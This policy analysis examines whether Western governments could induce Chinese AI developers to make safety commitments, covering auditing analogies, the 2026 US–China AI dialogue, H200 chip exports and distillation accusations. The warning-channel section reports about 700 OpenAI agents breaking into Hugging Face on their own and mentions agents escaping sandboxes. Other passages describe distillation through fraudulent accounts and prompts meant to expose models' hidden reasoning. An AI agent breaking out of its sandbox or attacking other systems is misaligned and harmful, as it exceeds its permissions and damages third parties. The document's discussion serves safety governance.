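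Politics has since made some of this work irrelevant. From 2025, American buyers could not get the federal tax credit for an electric car if its battery contained critical minerals processed in China, however carefully the refiner had checked the mines that supplied it. Congress ended the credit altogether that September. Several large auditing companies announced in 2020 that they would no longer inspect workplaces in Xinjiang because they could not do so freely. Since 2022, US law has presumed that anything made in Xinjiang involves forced labour unless the importer can prove otherwise, which is very hard without credible audits.

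### How far AI resembles these industries

Chinese AI developers are much easier to audit than Chinese factories in one respect, because only seven companies matter most, while hundreds of thousands hold quality certificates. An auditor could start with the first half of NESAS, the review of how a company works, which doesn't require agreement on what a dangerous model is. The auditor would check who can stop a release, whether the promised tests took place and whether anyone acted on the results.

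ISO already has a standard of this kind for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers a company's management system. Certification would go modestly further than signing the Alliance commitments, since an outsider would visit the company. But the standard sets no threshold for how much a model can help with hacking or biological weapons, so a developer could keep excellent records and still release a dangerous model.

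The second half of NESAS, product testing, has no good equivalent for AI yet. 3GPP's members had agreed on what a secure base station should do before anyone tested one. There is no agreed test for whether a model might help someone make a pathogen, and a new jailbreak can overturn a good result a week later. Inspectors also can't read a model's weights the way the Banbury staff read source code, so they can only run the model and see what it does.

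Open weights solve the problem that those inspectors could not solve. Anyone can compare the digital fingerprints of the file they downloaded and the file a laboratory tested to confirm that the two are identical. But the test result stops applying once someone retrains the model.

Buyers also have less leverage over a developer whose model can be copied. Apple could pressure Huayou by suspending its cobalt purchases because Huayou needed repeat sales, and a telecom operator can refuse Huawei's next shipment. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model has no later purchase to withhold. Only API customers and cloud hosts that pay the developer have that leverage, and few of them ask about severe risks.

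The minerals case suggests that customers can start asking their suppliers about harms that fall on other people. The violence in Congo did not hurt electronics companies, just as a bank is not hurt when someone misuses the AI model it relies on to attack a hospital. The electronics companies began checking where their minerals came from because a law made them disclose what they knew and because campaigners named their brands. A government could similarly require large companies to disclose which AI models their products use and what published tests of those models exist for hacking and biological misuse. Those companies would then ask Chinese developers about the tests.

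After the 2010 law, some buyers found it simpler to avoid central Africa than to investigate their suppliers there, which hurt honest miners too. Companies might likewise drop all Chinese models, even those from developers that had paid for good tests. To avoid becoming another ban, a disclosure rule would have to accept good results from any developer, including a Chinese one.

Huawei's experience will make Chinese developers wary of any such promise. The company opened its code for a decade and still lost the British 5G market after a decision in Washington. If Moonshot thought there was an even chance of a ban whatever its tests found, the benefit it expected from passing, K, would halve, while the tests would cost the same. A buyer can reduce this problem by promising only what it controls, such as a two-year contract partly paid in advance. The promise would also be more believable from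 a company in Brazil or Indonesia than from one in Britain, because the Brazilian and Indonesian governments have shown less interest in excluding Chinese technology.

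## The US–China government channel of 2026

Huawei's experience gives Chinese AI developers good reason to follow US–China relations. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but announced no rules that developers must follow.

### Beijing in May

Before 2026, the two governments had held one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* says the talks made no meaningful progress and that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* is more favorable, crediting the talks with the agreement later that year that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The governments then held no formal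 talks on AI risks for two years.

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May ended this freeze, but the two sides gave different accounts of what they would discuss. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue without naming any topics. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a protocol to keep "non-state" bad actors from exploiting the most powerful models. A strict protocol would stop Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba from publishing the weights of their best models, because anyone, including criminals, can use an open-weight model.

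CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found that the leaders discussed AI only lightly at the summit. Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but he announced that the dialogue had been established only on 20 September, more than four months later.

### New York and Washington in September

Bessent made that announcement in New York after meeting China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. Twelve days before the announcement, US agencies had accused six Chinese developers of copying American models, probably with the Chinese government's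 knowledge.

Xi then visited Washington. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. But in China's account of the talks, quoted in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi asked for more, telling Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

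At the end of the visit, both governments confirmed the dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their statements, which are almost identical except for the name. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's State Council kept "AI". The difference is mostly cosmetic, but it could cause trouble when officials define an incident, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, which would exclude an ordinary agent that escapes its sandbox.

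### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November Bessent described a more practical agenda, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on rented chips. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. On 20 November he said that he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, but gave no details (TVN24, *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*).

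The Chinese account was more formal but about as vague. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's readout also included promises of greater cooperation on AI and a joint action plan for the relationship as a whole. The US government had not yet published its own account, so the American version came from interviews and a press conference.

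The military statement is the clearest example of the difference. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi's reported words were about AI in general. If Bessent's account is right, the agreement extends the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to other major operations. But neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement could matter a great deal in a war, but it gives companies like MiniMax no inducement to make safety commitments.

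It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place as a separate event. The White House had promised the next exchange "by November", and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to mean the leaders' meeting. If so, the leaders discussed AI in a meeting of about an hour that also covered tariffs, farm exports and Taiwan.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AI will again have to compete for their attention with tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, both still unsettled. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group thinks both sides may prefer to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

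### Is the warning channel working?

The United States and China have agreed to the channel, but in November there was little sign that anyone could use it. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The reports from Shenzhen do not describe the channel as open.

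The channel's purpose is sensible. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on their own. If they had broken into Alibaba's cloud instead, Beijing might well have suspected American intelligence, and a quick call from Washington could have helped.

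Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism requires the two sides only to accept that they share a vulnerability, not to trust each other first. He said it would need named contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents. The record of earlier hotlines is discouraging. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

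A deeper problem is that governments often won't know about an incident until a company tells them. Lim and Kok point out that private-sector involvement is missing from the plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer reports a serious incident to its own government in time in 50 per cent of cases, that this government warns the other in 80 per cent of those, and that the other government then alerts the companies at risk in 70 per cent. The chance that a warning gets all the way through is

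0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28

The chance would double to 56 per cent if developers always reported, but would rise only to 35 per cent if the governments always warned each other. So far, the leaders have agreed only on warnings between the governments.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* makes a similar criticism of the officials, arguing that leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. The United States has CAISI, which tests models but has no say over releases. Which Chinese ministry takes part could matter a lot to companies. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* suggests the industry ministry for talks on applications and industry standards, and the foreign ministry for multilateral governance. The industry ministry already guides the Alliance, so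 it could pass companies a question about incident reports far more easily than a diplomat could.

### Warnings, test methods and political cover

Urgent warnings, such as an alert that escaped agents are attacking a developer's servers, are a poor inducement, though they are a good safety measure. Developers would value them, but a government could not sensibly withhold one from a company for lacking a safety framework, because the attack might spread to everyone else.

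After an incident, other developers would want to know how the agents got out, which safeguards failed and what stopped them. The two governments could share these later details only with developers that file their own reports. This would supply some K, the benefit that depends on conduct, and give companies a reason to report embarrassing incidents. The sharing would need care, because a report on how agents broke out of a sandbox is partly a set of instructions for doing so, and Chinese rules already restrict what companies may tell foreigners about undisclosed security flaws.

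Sharing test methods is easier to arrange but harder to use as a reward, because once both governments publish a method, any developer can use it without committing to anything. If CAISI explained its hijacking tests to a Chinese institute, DeepSeek could run them before a release and fix the worst problems, or show that an American result was unfair. Chinese developers might also be more willing to use an American method if Beijing had accepted it than if Washington had simply announced it. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanging evaluation methods and incident reports, but AI Safety in China quotes her as saying that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone.

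The channel's most immediate benefit may be political cover for companies that sign safety commitments. Xi has told an American president that AI must stay under human control, and a Chinese company that signed a pledge on loss of control could quote him. An American company could point to Trump's "minimum guardrails" if a senator asked why it had signed the same text as Alibaba. This lowers P, the political cost, for companies in both countries without requiring either government to give anything up.

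But a lower P makes a company more willing to sign without making it more willing to comply, because it gets the cover whether or not it complies. The cover is also weak because nobody has defined the guardrails. A company that promised to withhold a model above a fixed threshold could not claim that either president had asked for such a threshold.

### Governments first or companies first?

Some people would conclude that inducements aimed at companies are a distraction until the governments agree. A developer that slows down alone loses customers, and only governments can bind every rival at once. Chinese companies also look to Beijing before they act. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, argued before the May summit that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to create an effective global framework.

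Singer took the opposite view in January 2025. He argued that, with the governments making little progress, US and Chinese companies could put up "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent. He hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text and publish safety frameworks at the Paris summit. Companies' promises could then become the draft for a treaty.

Chinese developers have taken safety steps without a deal between Beijing and Washington, so the case for waiting for one is weaker than it sounds. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in the same month as the unproductive Geneva talks, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined during the two-year freeze. In August 2026, Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 before the new dialogue formally existed. In October, ByteDance created its safety department and Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data, though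 no agreement between the two governments required either step. Beijing's draft export controls may have influenced Moonshot, but that is a reason to try to influence Beijing, not evidence that companies need a deal between the two governments.

Singer's hope has also gone largely unmet, since none of the Chinese signatories is known to have published a framework. The governments also haven't visibly used the companies' commitments. Trump and Xi left "minimum guardrails" undefined, although 16 companies had promised two and a half years earlier to set thresholds for severe risks, which would have been a reasonable starting point. ORF Middle East, a think tank, noted after the May meeting that the bilateral talks were not yet integrated with the summit series that began at Bletchley. Bessent's plan to discuss testing before release overlaps with both company pledges, but there is no evidence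 that he took the idea from them.

In 2026, companies and governments acted without waiting for each other, and neither made much use of the other's work. This favours Singer on timing, since companies can evidently act first. It also means that inducements aimed at companies are not secondary, because the government channel so far offers no reward for testing a model or publishing a result. The channel also depends heavily on a good relationship between two men, one of whom has about two years left in office, and Bessent has said that the United States can hold these talks because it is ahead in AI. A framework published by a company could outlast both that relationship and the American lead.

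Companies could help the governments most now by writing a definition of a serious incident. Developers usually see incidents first, and they can distinguish an agent that crashes a test server from one that attacks someone else's server. A few American and Chinese developers could publish a short list of reportable events with a deadline for each, borrowing from the EU code's limits of 2 to 15 days. The list would reveal no technology and would not require anyone to delay a model. Officials preparing for Miami could then adopt or change it, which would be much quicker than starting from the word "minimum".

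## Whether Western inducements strengthen strategic rivals

Bessent thinks the United States can hold AI talks with China because it is ahead. Western governments might shrink that lead if they gave Chinese developers benefits in return for safety commitments. The objection to inducements on these grounds rests on three premises: the benefit makes a Chinese developer more capable or richer, the Chinese state or military shares in those gains, and the safety obtained in return is worth less than the benefit or cannot be checked.

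Inviting Chinese developers to a summit is unlikely to help China's army. Advanced chips are the hardest case and the best documented, because in 2026 the US government let Nvidia sell some to China under conditions.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. The Commerce Department halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision in August, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China*. But Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and production stopped later that month.

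In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. It is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips but roughly six times more powerful than the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). The US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. The following month, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse a licence and began to judge applications case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets these main conditions:

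- The sale must not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.
- The sale must comply with the existing controls on military users and uses.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that banned parties can't use the chips remotely.
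- An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' technical performance.

None of these conditions concerns the safety of the models the buyer will train. The Bureau of Industry and Security was willing to require an outside laboratory to test the chips, so it could also have asked for outside tests of the buyer's models. In the bureau's announcement, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

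Few of the H200 chips reached mainland China. In January 2026 Beijing gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy more than 400,000 between them, and in March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said many Chinese customers had placed orders. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers by May, each for up to 75,000 chips, but they held off buying after guidance from Beijing. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

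ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips by mid-August, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing was issuing import licences case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

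On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200, to China. It gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

### Would the chips make Chinese models better?

Western inducements would almost certainly strengthen strategic rivals. An H200 can do about 10^15 calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and a well-run cluster achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that per chip. ByteDance's 10,000 chips could therefore do about 4 × 10^18 calculations a second, enough to repeat one of China's largest training runs, at an estimated 2 × 10^25 calculations, in about 58 days. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could in theory do it in a day, although linking so many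 would be extremely difficult.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is among the best-known opponents of the sales. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he argued that access to millions of chips would determine whether China could match the United States in advanced AI. He feared that if China did, it might direct more talent and money to military uses and take a commanding lead. In January 2026 he compared the H200 decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Amodei has a commercial interest in the restrictions because Anthropic competes with cheaper Chinese models, but his argument about computing doesn't depend on his motives.

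Huang argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese rivals. Beijing's limits on chip imports give this some support, since it would have less reason to impose them if the imports posed no threat to Chinese chipmakers. But any damage to those chipmakers would take years to matter, while a developer can use imported chips to train a better model in months, so selling chips to China would strengthen Chinese AI at least in the short term.

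A few months matter because the American lead is short. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Amodei thought DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and AISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by four to seven months in hacking. These estimates compare models that outsiders can use, so the real gap could be larger or smaller if developers are holding back better ones.

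The lead is also the time that American developers can spend on safety tests without being overtaken. If chip sales cut it from seven months to four, the safety gained from Chinese developers in return would have to make up for the three months of testing time lost in the United States. Strict and credible promises might achieve this, because American developers would have less to fear from a rival that was also testing carefully.

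### Do a company's gains reach the military?

A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and that the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and the defence industry. Reuters could not verify the records. Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, so a developer might not be able to refuse.

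But the army doesn't need a developer's cooperation to use an open-weight model. In 2024 Chinese military researchers described an intelligence chatbot they had built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. An inducement therefore strengthens the army mainly by improving the next Chinese model.

The BIS rule bars military use of the H200. China also planned to keep the chips from its army, sensitive agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies because of security concerns, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews. Neither restriction stops the army from benefiting indirectly, because if ByteDance trains its chatbot on American chips, it needs fewer Chinese ones, and the army can use those.

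Revenue from foreign customers is much less worrying than access to chips. An extra $1.7 million in gross profit, which the developer in the earlier example earned by publishing its tests, would hardly change the military balance. The premise that inducements strengthen strategic rivals is strong for chips but weak for most of the other benefits.

### Can anyone check the safety obtained in return?

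The record so far favours the sceptics, since none of the three Chinese Seoul signatories is known to have published its promised safety framework. But open weights make some promises easier to check. CAISI and AISI tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 without relying on the developers' word, and they could also test whether a released model stayed below a promised hacking threshold. Such tests would not show whether a company had secretly used a more dangerous model internally, or had stopped a training run when it said it would.

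The order of payment matters as much as the test. Let h be the chance that a developer keeps its promise, V the value of the added safety if it does, and L the giver's loss from handing over the benefit. If the giver pays first, the offer is worth making when

h × V > L

Providing the inducement only after a reliable check changes the condition to V > L, because a developer that breaks its promise gets nothing. With V at 10 and L at 4, providing it first makes sense only if the developer is more than 40 per cent likely to comply. Providing it after the check makes sense at any chance above zero, ignoring the cost of the check. A seat at a forum has an L close to zero, so even a doubtful promise may justify offering one.

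Selling chips is a poor way to secure safety commitments, since the seller can't take the chips back if the developer later breaks its promise. Delivering them in instalments would help. Renting out computing power would help more, because the owner can cut off access, although the developer would keep any model it had already trained.

### Chips as a bargaining tool

Chinese companies want the chips. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, around three times its price a year earlier, according to one of CNA's sources. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules.

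But a company that wants H200s also needs Beijing's approval. Beijing fears dependence on American technology, wants customers for its own chipmakers, and reportedly suspects that H200s contain hidden vulnerabilities because they pass through the United States on their way to China. The technology publication The Information reported in July that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training, and wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for running finished models. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

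A chip offer therefore needs Beijing's consent as well as the developer's. Alibaba could write an excellent safety framework and still have its chips held in a Hong Kong warehouse. The developer would also have to trust Washington, which blocked the H20, allowed it again, approved the H200 and then restricted rented chips within 20 months. Trump has since suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. No developer would delay a model now for such an uncertain reward.

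Washington had also already used H200 sales for other purposes. Trump approved them after trade negotiations, with the US government taking a share of the revenue, so a safety condition would have had to compete with goals on tariffs and revenue. The scarcity of chips makes them a strong inducement, but it also makes other parts of the US government want to bargain with them.

Chinese developers can rent computing abroad without an import licence because the chips never enter China. Making outside safety tests a condition of BIS's licences for foreign data centres is probably the best way to use chip access to promote safety, although the extra training would still make Chinese models more capable.

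### Safety research that also improves models

Sharing safety knowledge could strengthen a rival because some of it also makes models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. This can teach the model to refuse requests for help making a nerve agent, but it also teaches the model to follow instructions, which customers will pay for.

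Testing can have a similar side effect. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, testers have to get the best possible performance out of it, and their methods may also improve its performance on ordinary tasks. For example, telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks of cooperating in each of four areas of safety work. The areas are verification (checking claims, such as how much computing a training run used), protocols (written procedures, including safety frameworks and rules for reporting incidents), infrastructure (shared software and computers) and evaluations (tests of what models can do).

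| Area | Advances AI capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives a rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

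Protocols carry the least risk because they mostly contain what everybody already knows. Verification is riskier because a partner could hide a backdoor in a jointly built checking system and then fake compliance, though publishing the code would make this harder. Infrastructure such as a computer cluster built for safety research can also be used to train a dangerous model. Joint tests for biological weapons or hacking could reveal specialist knowledge that neither government wants to share.

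These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of cooperation in each area. Some of them work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so they have a stake in showing that cooperation is feasible. Still, the reasoning behind the ranking is easy to check and mostly convincing.

An earlier workshop report, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was more optimistic. It treated safety and performance as separate areas of research, so that rivals could coordinate on one while limiting access to the other. The separation works for labelling AI-generated images, but not for human feedback, which serves both purposes. It works well for a published safety framework, the most important thing Western governments could ask of Chinese developers. Helping Zhipu write thresholds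 and decide who can stop a release would barely improve the abilities of its next model.

### Nuclear locks

The United States has helped a rival with safety before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

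The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this case along with American failures to cooperate with Russia and China. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), he found that sharing more complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Rivals could therefore share a simple rule for reporting incidents much as they shared the early locks, but jointly testing a model's ability to design pathogens would be more like sharing complex technology.

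RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that the United States may want to make its competitors safer out of self-interest, but considers protocols and incident reporting less risky than technical cooperation. It also recommends that experts build relationships early, because cooperation in a crisis may depend on them. These forms of engagement don't require selling chips to China.

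The comparison has limits because human feedback can make a model more useful, while a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful. Governments also keep control of their warheads, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

### The distillation accusations

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun of copying American models through distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Developers often use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The agencies objected to what they called an industrial-scale effort to extract restricted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

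dpa-AFX's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that the agencies described large networks of fraudulent accounts, bulk queries, and prompts designed to expose the models' hidden reasoning. They dated the activity back to at least late 2024. Anews' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of malicious copying of AI technology* (2026) quotes their view that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered the copying.

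Anthropic had already alleged that three Chinese laboratories held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Anthropic later reported further attempts by seven laboratories. Outsiders can't see Anthropic's logs and don't know how much the copied answers improved any Chinese model. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development, which is a stronger claim than these figures can prove.

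China denied the accusations. A spokesperson for its embassy in Washington called them a deliberate attack on the progress of Chinese AI. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry attributed that progress to self-reliance and called for more cooperation on AI between China and the United States. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that Chinese officials also pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. That is true, but it doesn't answer the claim about fraudulent accounts.

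Bessent responded by threatening sanctions and Entity List designations for covert distillation that amounted to theft. Less than two weeks later, he announced the AI dialogue with Beijing. In November he complained about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting certain Nvidia chips, according to Head Topics. He evidently sees no contradiction in discussing AI risks with China while trying to slow its developers. Beijing objects to the restrictions but has kept talking, so China may cooperate without being offered chips.

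If the accusations are true, Chinese developers were already gaining capability from American companies without promising anything, so an inducement would add less to what they had. But the accusations also make generous offers harder to defend, especially legal access to the best American models in return for outside safety tests, which might otherwise look attractive. A developer could use that access to collect training data, and the American company could cut it off only after detecting the copying.

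### Which benefits transfer the most?

The table ranks the main benefits by how much capability they transfer, from least to most. The ranking is a judgement, and the details of an offer could move it up or down.

| Benefit | What the developer gains | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public standing or a seat at a forum | Contacts and reputation | Yes |
| Help with protocols and incident reports | Better procedures, with little effect on capability | Only future help |
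| Foreign customers' trust | Some revenue and experience with users | Yes, customers can leave |
| Joint tests for hacking or biological weapons | Possibly sensitive knowledge and ways to improve models | Only future tests |
| Access to leading American models | Potential training data | Only future access |
| Rented advanced chips | Computing for new models | Only future use |
| Purchased advanced chips | Computing for years | No |

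The objection is therefore strongest against chip sales and weakest against standing and forum seats. Foreign customers' trust falls in between, because a developer that earns it can spend the extra profit on research and may take sales from American competitors, but keeps the benefit only as long as customers keep buying.

Amodei's opposition to selling chips is compatible with RAND's case for engagement, because a government can restrict access to computing power and still help Chinese developers write safety frameworks. If benefits like this fail to change what developers do, the government would face the harder choice of whether to let a company like Moonshot rent chips for a few months in exchange for a strict, verified promise.
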